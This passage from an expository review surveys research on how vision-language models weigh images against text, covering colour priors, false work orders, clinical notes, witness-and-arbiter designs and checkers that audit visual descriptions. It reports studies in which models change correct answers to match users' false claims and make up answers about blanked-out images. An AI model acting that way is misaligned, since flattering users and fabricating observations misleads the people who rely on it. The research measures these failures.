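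The model's own answer separated edited pictures from originals less well. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the probability it gave to "not visible" scored 0.82, averaging 42 per cent for edited pictures and 9 per cent for originals. The model was responding to the edits, but often not strongly enough to answer that the part was missing.

When the researchers added a vector to the model's internal state, correct "not visible" answers rose from 28 to 65 per cent in one test, but false alarms on the originals also rose, from 3 to 22 per cent. A factory might accept that trade if shipping a faulty gearbox costs far more than a second inspection. Telling the model to act as a careful inspector and work step by step also raised correct answers, from 29 to 46 per cent.

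These results suggest that the model loses the information that a part is missing when it turns its internal state into an answer. But the probe may have learned to detect editing instead of absence. A generative editor redrew 64 per cent of the edited pictures, often at a new size, which could leave traces throughout the image. Probes trained on a region far from the missing part scored 0.734, about the same as the 0.727 for probes trained on the part's own location. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to run the originals through the same editor without removing anything, so that both sets of pictures carried similar traces.

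### A purple banana and a copied number

Wording can strengthen a learned prior even when it contains no false claim. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple, and drew a box around each one. They asked six models for the colour of "the banana" or "the object" in the box. On clear pictures, naming the banana made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. Naming an object with no typical colour had no such effect. The models still reported the altered colour on 64 to 79 per cent of clear pictures.

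When the researchers removed the colour from the photographs, the name's relative influence grew in five of the six models. This fits Hohwy's proposal that expectations matter more when the visual evidence is weak.

Another of their experiments tested whether models weight text and images by reliability, as the pressure-gauge estimate requires. A picture showed a marker on a ruled line, and a sentence gave a range for its position. All six models relied more on the image when it was more reliable than the text, but their reliance rose only 11 to 82 per cent as steeply as it should have. Between 39 and 78 per cent of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that gives the midpoint on seven trials out of ten and reads the image on the other three will seem to give the image an average weight of 0.3, even though it never combines the two sources.

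### Which layers let the prior win

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tried to find the layers where a model settles a conflict between an image and a learned prior. They tested three models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. The models usually answered correctly when asked what colour "this" strawberry is. When asked what colour "most" strawberries are, their accuracy fell to between 38 and 47 per cent, because they often reported the colour in the picture. So the image can also wrongly override the prior, not just the reverse.

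The researchers converted the vector at each layer into an answer, as if the model had stopped there. On questions about "most" strawberries, the typical colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, and then the colour in the picture often replaced it. Adding a vector at a few of these layers shifted most of the remaining answers towards the pictured colour.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the opposite error, in which a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". In the ten models they tested, the internal vectors for a blue banana and an ordinary one differed about as much when a model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Probes could also read the colour a tenth of the way through every model, about equally well in both cases. Whether a model answered correctly depended much more on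 how strongly its last layer favoured the colour in the image over the colour expected from prior knowledge.

They then took the internal vectors for an ordinary banana and inserted them while the model processed the blue one. This switched 60 to 84 per cent of the answers to the typical colour, and in most models replacing the image tokens alone had about the same effect. The test proves that the answer depends on what the image tokens contain at that layer. It is weaker evidence that a later process overrides that content, because inserting the vectors for a yellow banana should produce "yellow" on any theory.

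Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, traced the prior to certain attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads, mostly in the second half of the model, strongly affected the choice. Switching off the heads that promoted the prior changed 68 to 96 per cent of answers from the typical colour to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5 per cent of the answers that already followed the picture.

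This result doesn't show that a factory should switch off these heads in its inspection model. The researchers found them by asking what colour an object usually is, so the typical colour was the right answer. They also excluded cases in which a model misreported the colour in the picture, the kind of error the factory wants to prevent.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied errors in which a model gives the expected answer instead of the one the image shows, such as answering "parrot" when a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder. In eleven open models, they found the depth at which visual evidence moves from the image tokens to the position where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the 20 attention heads that did most to carry this evidence corrected only 12 to 33 per cent of these errors.

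| Study | What the researchers located | Depth in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Layers where an added vector best moved colour answers towards the image | About 50–75% |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Layer where the image's colour overtakes the typical colour | 36–71% |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Start of the layers where the choice forms | 52–76% |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | Layer where the image's evidence reaches the answer position | 53–74% |

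These ranges overlap, although the studies measured different things. They also help explain why two studies got seemingly conflicting results from intervening at the answer position. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced only the vector there, almost nothing changed, whereas Lietzow and colleagues changed many answers. Nooralahzadeh's team swapped one picture for another, often at a depth where the evidence was probably still in the image tokens. Lietzow's team kept the picture fixed and swapped the question.

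Other studies suggest that models often fail to use what they encode. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that this failure explains 84 per cent of the errors in a LLaVA model and 70 per cent of those in a Qwen model. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), deeper layers attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the model's answer is wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same for pictures of three-legged animals and altered logos.

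These findings need some caution, because a probe can detect information that the model cannot use. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) warns that finding the right answer in a middle layer does not show that the model "knows" it. Most of the internal evidence also comes from open models much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, for conflicts about familiar colours and objects, the evidence mostly points to a failure after the encoder. It is less informative about counting and judging positions, which caused most of the wrong answers in Kelly's test.

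### What insulation could repair

A model can still answer from expectation even when its visual features are insulated from text. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision uses cross-attention and has no image tokens among its words, so text cannot change its visual features. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, its answers followed the image in only 74.5 per cent of conflicts between the image and the prior. The other ten models, including one with no vision encoder, ranged from 64 to 82 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

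Withholding the text altogether would do more. A model can't copy a number from text it never receives, and a false work order can't alter its image tokens. Withholding text can also weaken a learned prior indirectly. When Vankadaru and DuTell added words that strengthened the prior, three LLaVA models gave the answer that matched the image less often. Experiments that withhold text can measure how much accuracy is gained and lost.

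But the models in MissingBench saw only a picture and a question, with no misleading text, and many of them still listed a missing part as present when the question didn't name it. A context-blind witness, which describes the image without seeing the work order, would have the same weakness. If it used one of those nine models and the missing clips were as hard to notice as the missing parts in the test, it would overlook 30 to 60 per cent of them. Insulation would also keep out a true report that the clip was missing, which might correct some of these mistakes.

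## What withholding the text does to accuracy

Lai and Huang's September 2026 study is the most direct test of the accuracy a witness gains and loses by not seeing the text. It has 998 cases, each with an image, a question and a sentence of text, and it varies when a model reads the sentence.

Half of the images were ordinary photographs. The other 499 were AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, such as ice cream in a microwave. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer the picture supports, and one true, one false and one irrelevant sentence. For the AI-generated pictures, the false sentence described the normal scene, so it agreed with what a model would predict. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Six models were tested in April and May 2026, and newer ones have followed.

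### The same sentence at different points

Under joint conditioning, a model received the image, the question and the sentence in one call and was told to prefer the image if it conflicted with the sentence. In the witness-only arrangement, the model received the image and the question but not the sentence, and its description of the image counted as the answer. The full arrangement passed this description to an arbiter, a second call that also received the question and the sentence but not the image. A "leaky" version used the same two calls but also gave the witness the sentence.

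On odd pictures paired with false sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 7.9 per cent under joint conditioning and 49.7 per cent as a blind witness without an arbiter. With an arbiter, it scored 63.7 per cent when the witness was leaky and 84.2 per cent when it was blind.

The rise from 7.9 to 84.2 per cent does not isolate the effect of insulation, because the two arrangements also differ in their instructions and number of calls. Comparing the leaky witness with the blind one is fairer, since both have an arbiter. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the gain in percentage points from withholding the sentence.

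| Model | Joint | Blind witness alone | Leaky witness and arbiter | Blind witness and arbiter | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 | +20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 | +8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 | +3.5 |
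| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | −5.2 |

GPT-5.1 gained 76.3 points in total, 55.8 of them while the witness could still read the false sentence. For the other models, withholding made a much smaller difference. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2 to 3 points. It is probably smaller, because both runs used the same pictures. The gains for GPT-5.1 and Claude are too large to be chance. The other four differences are small enough that a repeat might change their order, or even the sign of one.

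The comparison may also make insulation look slightly better than it is. The leaky witness was told that the text might contain important information and was invited to use it. A witness that saw the same text without this encouragement might have made fewer mistakes.

Qwen3-VL Instruct did best under joint conditioning, and Lai and Huang count it among the models that use text as a scaffold for interpreting an image. It correctly called one insect a cricket under joint conditioning, but the blind arrangement produced "grasshopper or katydid". In the table, however, splitting the task in two lowered the model's score by 13.3 points, and withholding the sentence then raised it by 3.5. Withholding the sentence lowered the score only for Kimi K2.5. Kimi also adopted the false claim more often with a blind witness and an arbiter (29.1 per cent) than under joint conditioning (23.0), perhaps because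 the arbiter couldn't check the picture.

In five of the six models, a blind description alone scored lower than the joint answer, and adding the arbiter raised accuracy by 20 to 44 points. Some of that gain may come from the arbiter turning a long description into a direct answer. Asked about an ancient warrior holding an electric guitar, Kimi's witness mentioned the guitar and then listed spears, swords and shields. The arbiter answered "electric guitar".

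### What the questions asked

That witness had no false sentence to copy, but it had the question, and many questions ask what is usual. One asks what utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl. The picture shows a fork, so the benchmark counts "fork" as right and "spoon" as wrong, although "spoon" correctly answers the question as worded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 8.6 per cent when given just the picture and the question. It probably saw many of the odd objects but answered the questions literally.

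The instructions handled this ambiguity differently. Under joint conditioning, the model was told to prefer the image when it conflicted with the text. The arbiter's instructions went further, telling it to answer for the particular image rather than for what is typical, and to accept abnormal scenes. So the arbiter not only worked without the text but also had guidance on how to read the question.

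If that guidance mattered, the arbiter should have helped even when there was no falsehood to keep out, and it did. With true sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 17.8 per cent under joint conditioning and 79.4 per cent with a blind witness and an arbiter. That gain of 61.6 points is more than three quarters of the gain with false sentences. With irrelevant sentences, the gain was 49.5 points. When the sentence was true, all six models did better with the blind witness and arbiter than under joint conditioning.

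Under joint conditioning, five of the six models scored higher with a false sentence than with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 66.7 per cent with false sentences and 44.1 with true ones. This may be because a false sentence obviously conflicts with the image, which triggers the instruction to prefer the image, while a true sentence creates no conflict and leaves the model free to answer with what is usual. The result is harder to explain if the models simply believed what they read.

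This doesn't fully explain why true sentences lowered accuracy below the level with no text in three models, by 8.4 points in GPT-5.1, 12.2 in Gemini and 13.6 in Qwen3-VL Thinking. Lai and Huang suggest that text can disrupt how some models interpret an unusual image even when it describes the image correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has separately checked whether the "true" sentences are true. In the other three models, true sentences raised accuracy, by almost 21 points in Claude and by 2 to 4 points in Kimi and Qwen3-VL Instruct.

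### A rule that favours the witness

The benchmark always treats the image as right, so ignoring the text would never lower a system's score. In line with this design, the arbiter was instructed to trust the witness over the text whenever the witness's stated confidence was above 0.7, and to fall back on the text when confidence was below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the evidence. In a factory with poor lighting, the witness might be confident but wrong, and the text right.

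Much of the gain came from the rule about which source takes precedence. In another test, one call to GPT-5.1 described the image, and a second call combined the description with the false sentence, with instructions to use its "best judgment" if the two conflicted. This setup scored 11.8 per cent. A factory that adopts two calls without deciding which source takes precedence may therefore gain very little accuracy.

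The witness's confidence scores were of little use to the arbiter. Lai and Huang simulated a system that used Claude's arbitrated answer when the witness's score met a cutoff and Claude's joint answer otherwise. Moving the cutoff anywhere from 0 to 0.85 barely changed accuracy, because the scores were nearly always high.

With good instructions, GPT-5.1 also recovered most of its lost accuracy in a single call with the false sentence in view. The researchers asked it to list the visual evidence, list the text's claims separately, state whether they conflicted, and then answer, giving priority to the image. It scored 73.5 per cent, about ten points higher than with a leaky witness and an arbiter. Withholding the text still produced the best score.

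The collapse to 7.9 per cent also depended on who wrote the false sentences. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the odd pictures and tested four models on them. GPT-5.1's joint score rose to 68 per cent, and the blind witness and arbiter scored 85. The other three models now did better under joint conditioning:

| Model | Joint | Blind witness alone | Blind witness and arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
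| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 61 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 60 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 84 | 54 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88 | 59 | 72 |

This smaller test had no leaky witness, so we can't tell whether withholding the text or splitting the task caused the losses. But the results show that a factory choosing an arrangement can't assume that a ranking from one set of false sentences will hold for another.

How strongly the false text is worded also matters. Two thirds of the original false sentences made an explicit assertion about the image. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote them, GPT-5.1 scored 48.3 per cent with vaguer claims and 39.1 per cent with more hedged ones, both above its 26.3 per cent with no text.

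### When the text is usually true

Clinical notes are a better test of how much insulation reduces accuracy, because they often contain information that the image lacks. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten models could choose the main finding in each of 240 chest X-rays from 12 options. A radiologist supplied three kinds of text to go with the images: the reason for the scan, a report on an earlier scan, and a preliminary note on the current one. Each kind had a genuine version and one rewritten to point to a different finding.

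Let I be a model's accuracy with the image alone, T its accuracy with true text and F its accuracy with misleading text. If a share p of the texts are true, reading them gives an average accuracy of pT + (1 − p)F. This equals I when

p = (I − F) / (T − F)

Above that share, reading the text raises average accuracy, and below it the model does better without the text. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4 per cent with the image alone, which gives these break-even points:

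| Text given to GPT-5.5 | Accuracy with true text (%) | Accuracy with misleading text (%) | Break-even share of true texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 37.1 | 27.9 | 27% |
| Earlier report | 41.2 | 15.4 | 58% |
| Preliminary note | 70.8 | 10.8 | 33% |

Even though a misleading note lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by almost 20 points, the model would still benefit on average from reading notes if more than a third of them were true. The preliminary note is an extreme case because the radiologist took the true version from the current scan's own report, so it contained the answer. The earlier report is more like what a hospital system would retrieve, and a considerably larger share of those reports would have to be true for the model to break even.

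These models were also poor at reading X-rays. The best scored 35.8 per cent with the image alone, where guessing would score about 8 per cent. A model with better vision would lose less accuracy without the text.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of judging whether a chest X-ray was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83 per cent of the time with matching clinical text, 18 per cent with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and 67 per cent with the image alone. The same formula gives a break-even share of about 75 per cent.

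Average accuracy seems to favour joint conditioning, since most hospitals would hope that more than three quarters of their records match the patient. But GPT-5 also scored 83 per cent with the text and no image. With the same text and an X-ray showing the opposite diagnosis, it still scored 82 per cent. Its answers used almost nothing from the X-ray, so a doctor who had already read the notes would learn very little from them.

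Misleading text also usually steered the models towards a particular answer, while misleading pictures mostly confused them. Averaged over the ten models that Lee and colleagues tested, a misleading note overturned 78 per cent of the answers that were correct with the image alone, and 85 per cent of the new answers named the finding in the note. An arrow pointing to the wrong part of the X-ray overturned 62 per cent, but only about 17 per cent of those new answers named the finding that the radiologist had paired with the case. Some of these changes came from the models' instability, since genuine text and pictures also overturned 29 per cent of correct answers.

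Instructions helped here too, though less than in Lai and Huang's test. GPT-5.5 abandoned 76.7 per cent of its correct answers when given a misleading note. Telling it that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference, but telling it to prefer the image when the image and note disagreed cut the figure to 41.1 per cent.

Strong models need less protection from merely irrelevant text. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86 to 84 per cent, while that of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, fell from 79 to 66 per cent.

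### Claims that arrive after the answer

A look-first system depends on the model keeping to its first account after it reads more text. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested this with users who made false claims about clock faces, pathology slides, maths figures and photographs of people. It included only questions that a model had first answered correctly. In one condition, the false claim arrived with the question. In the other, the user made the claim after the model had written out its reasoning and answer, then asked it to reconsider. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to match the user's claim.

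| Model | Claim with the question | Claim after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9 | 10.8 |

Answering first protected Grok very well and Mistral slightly, but it made Claude and Gemini more likely to give way. The request to reconsider may itself have suggested that the first answer was wrong. A tendency to defer to later messages could also explain why a true detector report in MissingBench helped more when it came after the model's first answer. Models with that tendency would improve when the later message is true and get worse when it is false.

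A flat statement of the wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure. When it came with the question, it changed 58 per cent of answers on average, compared with 45 per cent for claims of authority and 40 per cent for claims that other people agreed. This is a problem for inspection because work orders are normally written as flat statements.

Islam and colleagues also took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the false claim was introduced, and asked for a final answer with the claim still present. This corrected 79.2 per cent of the wrong answers on maths figures, but only 31.4 per cent on pathology slides. The test covered only the hardest cases and three models, but it shows that an arbiter given a correct account can still agree with the user's false claim.

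Another possible remedy is to have the model re-read the image without the user's objection. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested this on moral judgements about pictures, alongside a prompt that asked models to reason step by step from what they saw. Both helped, but the prompt helped more. On one benchmark, it cut how often models gave way to the user from 61 to about 2 per cent.

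Longer conversations can make matters worse. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in six-turn dialogues about real photographs. In the third turn, the user asked a question that assumed something false, such as the presence of an object that wasn't there. The next two turns built on that assumption, and in the sixth the user asked the model to look closely at the image again.

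Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 62 per cent of the first questions correctly, 11 per cent of the fifth and 74 per cent of the sixth. GPT-5 went from 68 to 49 to 78 per cent. Each turn used a different kind of question, so the changes don't measure the effect of the false assumption alone. Accuracy had already fallen sharply in the second turn, before the user said anything false. But the recovery in the sixth turn shows that the models could still use the image. Qwen3-VL uses a causal mask, so the later conversation couldn't have altered the image tokens that came before it. Qwen3-VL-32B still fell to 9 per cent and recovered to 69, so the failure must have come when it used those tokens to answer.

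Kimi K2.5 was right 65 per cent of the time in both the first and fifth turns. It was also the only model in Lai and Huang's test that scored lower with a blind witness than with a leaky one. Withholding false text has less to offer a model that already resists it.

### Weighing the sources together

If models weighted text and images correctly, withholding the text would not be necessary for accuracy. In Xie and Alanwar's ruler experiment, an image and a sentence each gave a marker's position, and models adjusted too little for how reliable each source was. If the image puts the marker at 0.60 and the sentence puts it at 0.50, an answer of 0.53 gives the image a weight of 0.3, because it lies three tenths of the way from the sentence's value to the image's.

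If a sharper picture raised the ideal weight on the image by 0.4, Qwen3-VL-32B, which adjusted most, would raise its weight by about 0.33, and Phi-4-multimodal, which adjusted least, would raise its weight by only about 0.04. The two models that read the ruler worst also adjusted least.

The models sometimes gave the picture too little weight and sometimes too much. When the researchers removed the ruler's markings, so that the picture showed only a rough position, five models gave it almost no weight. With a clean picture and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the picture a weight of 0.70, which was too high. A factory that knew the size of each source's errors could avoid both mistakes by combining separate readings, as in the pressure-gauge example.

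Xie and Alanwar's robot experiments suggest where such bad weights may come from. The experiments used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. In one set of tasks, ten different goals share a single scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal. In another, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a robot could learn to recognise the task from the scene and ignore the instruction.

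The researchers kept the scene fixed and swapped in the instruction for a different task. When only the words identified the task, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97 per cent of the time. When the layout identified the task, the policy followed the new instruction at most 1 per cent of the time and almost always did the task the layout suggested. Another policy, π0.5, also scored 97 per cent in the first setting. In the second, it followed the new instruction 28 per cent of the time, did the scene's usual task 30 per cent of the time, and completed neither 42 per cent of the time.

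Here the policy relied on the image rather than the words, so text doesn't always dominate. A policy may learn to neglect whichever source adds nothing during training. An inspection model trained on accurate work orders could likewise learn to ignore the photograph, and hiding the work order later would not teach it to use the photograph.

However, a direct test of this explanation did not give the expected result. Xie and Alanwar trained a policy on pictures in which a coloured square in the corner always identified the task. The policy hardly used the square, and it still followed a conflicting instruction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without the square. It could already follow instructions, so training did little to make it learn a new signal. Which source a model relies on may therefore depend on what it learned first as well as on what the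 training data make redundant.

### Asking the witness less

Even when a model is given no text except a question, the question alone can mislead it. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open-weight models questions about blanked-out images. In 28.1 per cent of cases, a model's internal outputs showed that it had registered that the image was missing, but it still made up an answer. In a human check, 80 per cent of these answers gave no hint that the image was blank. The newer Qwen3-VL models almost never did this, but in two older families, larger models did it more than smaller ones.

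One response is to hide the original question from the vision model too. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, built a system called VISTA, in which a language model that can't see the image puts short questions to a vision-language model that acts as a sensor. The sensor receives only the image and the current short question, not the original question, the answer options or the earlier exchange. It may report simple facts, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is or how many there are, and is instructed to reject anything that needs interpretation.

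In one example, the question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. An ordinary model answers yes based on the scaffolding and work clothes. VISTA's reasoner changes the question to what the men are doing, and concludes that they aren't assembling anything.

The researchers trained the reasoner by reinforcement learning on 641 questions and left the sensor unchanged. The main test was SpuriVerse, 1,200 questions about images with misleading associations that tend to produce wrong answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the sensor, VISTA scored 53.8 per cent, 16.3 points more than the same vision model answering directly. With Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the gain was 6.8 points. Part of the larger gain came from reasoning in steps, since Qwen2.5-VL alone scored 47.4 per cent when it reasoned before answering. VISTA beat the best single-model version by 6.4 points with either sensor.

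Once the reasoner was trained, the restriction made little difference on ordinary questions. On a sample from SeedBench, a general test, VISTA scored 1 to 2 points higher than the same vision models answering directly. Before training, it had scored 6 to 7 points lower. Letting the sensor answer any question lowered VISTA's SpuriVerse score by 2.4 points and raised its SeedBench score by 0.9. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a narrow channel keeps out misleading associations along with some useful ones.

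None of these questions came with a false caption or work order, so the results show some protection against learned expectations but don't show how VISTA would handle false text. The reasoner writes its questions after reading everything else. If it had read that the batch has black clips, it might send the sensor the question "Is the black clip in the slot?", which includes that claim. Fixing the questions in advance would prevent this, but it would also remove the follow-up questions that make VISTA flexible.

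Ye and colleagues had reviewers examine 100 of VISTA's wrong answers. The reviewers traced 56 per cent to the sensor, which had misread the image or rejected a reasonable question, and 28 per cent to the reasoner. The reasoner could sometimes catch a sensor mistake. In one case, the sensor kept reporting two people in an image because it was counting sculptures. The reasoner queried what was in the image and how many sculptures there were, detected the contradiction, and answered correctly.

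## Does insulation make a system easier to oversee?

Reviewers could trace most of VISTA's wrong answers to either the sensor or the reasoner, because the two exchanged written questions and answers. A supervisor may want to trace errors this way even if insulation doesn't improve accuracy. An insulated visual report might also give the supervisor a record to replay, let an independent system check the model's claims, and leave outsiders fewer ways to manipulate the model. These benefits don't always occur together, and some don't require insulation.

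### A record that someone can replay

To find out how an insulated model described a photograph a year earlier, an investigator can rerun it on the photograph without the conversation. The factory could also rerun a model that read the photograph and the conversation together, but only if it had kept every message. For replay, insulation mainly reduces what the factory has to store.

A model can give the same description twice and still be wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, even GPT-6.2 Astra repeated most of its mistakes.

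The investigator also has to understand the record. The factory could store the vectors from the model's vision encoder, which a work order can't alter, but that doesn't make them readable. A checksum, the short code computers use to verify a file, also depends only on the photograph, and nobody can tell from it whether a clip is missing. Reading a vector takes a probe, and it can be hard to establish what the probe has detected, as with the possible traces of editing in MissingBench.

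People can read a written description, but it leaves out anything the witness didn't mention. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with a parlour game where one person describes a picture and another tries to draw it without seeing it. The drawing never matches the original, but it is close enough for a third person to guess the subject. An investigator who has only the description is like the person drawing. From "gearbox housing with a clip in the right-hand slot", they could sketch a sound gearbox, but not the slight tilt that showed the clip was loose.

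The words that do appear can also mislead. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared their meaning. A witness might write "seated" when a clip touches the slot, and a supervisor might think the clip has locked. The factory can reduce this risk by defining such terms in the fixed question.

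### A checker that hasn't seen the answer

The colleagues who verified the Mayfield fingerprint knew what the first examiner had concluded. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan et al., 2026) describes a check that avoids this problem, applied to AI models that solve visual maths problems step by step. With each step, the model must state the visual fact it relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or say that the step needs none. A separate extractor, which receives the image and the question but not the solution, lists the measurements it finds, the relations between parts, and how the figure fits together.

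A program then compares the model's claims with the extractor's list and gives each claim a support score p between 0 and 1. A clear claim with no match on the list scores 0. For M claims, the overall reliability is

r = exp[(1/M) Σ log(p + 0.000001)]

This is a geometric mean, so a single unsupported claim pulls it down sharply. Another formula turns r into a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

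The method multiplies the score of every step that depends on the image by this weight. Suppose a solution contains five visual claims. If each has a support score of 0.9, r is 0.9 and the weight is 0.98. If one of them scores 0 instead, r falls to 0.06 and the weight to about 0.01. The scores of all the visual steps shrink almost to zero, which means the checker gives no judgment on them either way.

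That is a reasonable response to a false premise, but the extractor also makes mistakes. People who checked its lists for 534 problems found that the images did not support 18 per cent of the listed facts, and the lists left out 8 per cent of the facts needed for a solution. If each true claim has an independent 92 per cent chance of being matched, at least one of five true claims will go unmatched about a third of the time. The method would then discount a solution whose claims about the image were all true. A factory could accept this if a discount only led to a person checking, but not if it led to the housing being scrapped.

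The check also depends on the model declaring when it has used the image. In an audit of 1,780 steps, models failed to declare image use in 5.9 per cent of the steps that needed the image. The rate was 10.6 per cent for the smallest model and 1.2 per cent for the largest.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wang, Guan and colleagues changed what the checker received and scored, out of 100, how well it recognised correct and incorrect steps.

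| What the checker received | Score |
|---|---|
| Image and structured list of facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a prose caption | 63.4 |
| Image alone | 62.1 |
| Image and a scrambled list of facts | 59.8 |
| Structured list of facts, no image | 54.9 |
| Neither image nor list | 48.2 |

Adding the structured list to the image raised the checker's score by more than five points, while adding a caption raised it by only about one. A scrambled list was worse than no list, so a bad record can do more harm than a missing one. Removing the image lowered the score by 12.5 points, even when the checker kept the list. A supervisor's checking system should therefore receive the image as well as the description of it.

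The weighting formula probably contributed little to these scores, because this test counted a step as correct if its score was above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number can't change its sign. Showing the checker the facts probably contributed most. The weight can matter more when the method ranks whole solutions. Using the method to choose the best of eight solutions raised one model's accuracy from 45.4 to 55.2 per cent, while an earlier checker raised it to 50.7 per cent.

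### Two audits of the same descriptions

A checker can be another vision-language model or a different kind of system. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*. They prompted models to answer questions about social scenes in three stages: describing what is visible, interpreting the situation, and applying social norms. They audited 200 of the descriptions for each of two models on each of two benchmarks.

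GPT-5.2 split the descriptions into separate claims and compared them with the images. Of the claims it did judge, it rated 88 to 92 per cent as supported. Grounding DINO, a system that searches an image for any object a user names, found 72 to 86 per cent of the objects that the descriptions mentioned.

These figures measure different things, because the detector can check objects but not a claim such as "the two people are facing each other". Neither checker is fully reliable. GPT-5.2 may share weaknesses with the models it checked, and two of the detectors Luo and colleagues tried reported most of the missing parts in MissingBench as present.

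Even at the higher figures, many descriptions would contain at least one mistake. The descriptions made five to seven claims each on average, so if errors were independent, only 43 to 57 per cent of descriptions would have every claim supported. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult images.

Both audits also fail to count omissions, so a description that never mentioned the empty slot could get a perfect score. Wang, Guan and colleagues did count missing facts, which they could do only because people had worked out which facts each problem required. Similarly, a factory can reject any description that doesn't cover every place on its fixed inspection list.

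Withholding the first model's answer stops a checker from copying it, but the checker can still make the same mistake, as the models in MissingBench often did. A factory that adds more checkers should therefore measure how often they fail on the same photographs, as well as how often each one fails.

### Bad seeing or bad thinking

If an inspection model gives a wrong answer, an engineer needs to know whether to improve its vision or its reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, separate the two by having a model write what it sees and what it infers in separate passages. They then give the question and the visual passages to a language model that can't see the image. If this "blindfolded" model reaches the right answer, the visual passages must have contained enough information, so if the original model got the question wrong, its reasoning was probably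 at fault.

The researchers used this test in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises every word of a failed attempt equally, so a model can unlearn accurate descriptions because of bad reasoning that followed them. Suppose that the penalty A is −0.4. The new method changes it for the words in the visual passages to

A + c|A| if the account was sufficient

A − d|A| if it was not

where c and d are positive settings. If both are 0.5, the penalty is −0.2 for a sufficient account and −0.6 for an insufficient one.

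Rewarding the visual account separately improved vision without much effect on reasoning. On V*, a test of fine visual detail, the fully trained model scored 86.6 and a version rewarded only for its final answers scored 79.7. On MathVista, which depends more on reasoning, they scored 73.8 and 74.4.

Three people also judged whether the visual accounts were sufficient in 979 cases, and the blindfolded test matched their majority verdict in 86.3 per cent of them. The majority disagreed with 44 of the test's 594 verdicts of "sufficient" (7 per cent), but with 90 of its 385 verdicts of "insufficient" (23 per cent). An engineer who used this test would therefore wrongly blame the model's vision in almost a quarter of the cases rated insufficient, usually because the blindfolded model had failed to reason from a good account.

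A visual account can be sufficient without coming from the image. If the work order says that the clip is in place and the model copies this into its visual account, the blindfolded model will answer correctly whenever the work order is true. The original model would then score well on vision even if it had ignored the photograph. Wang, Xu and colleagues' model writes its visual passages after reading the question, and often after some reasoning, so those passages are not insulated from the text.

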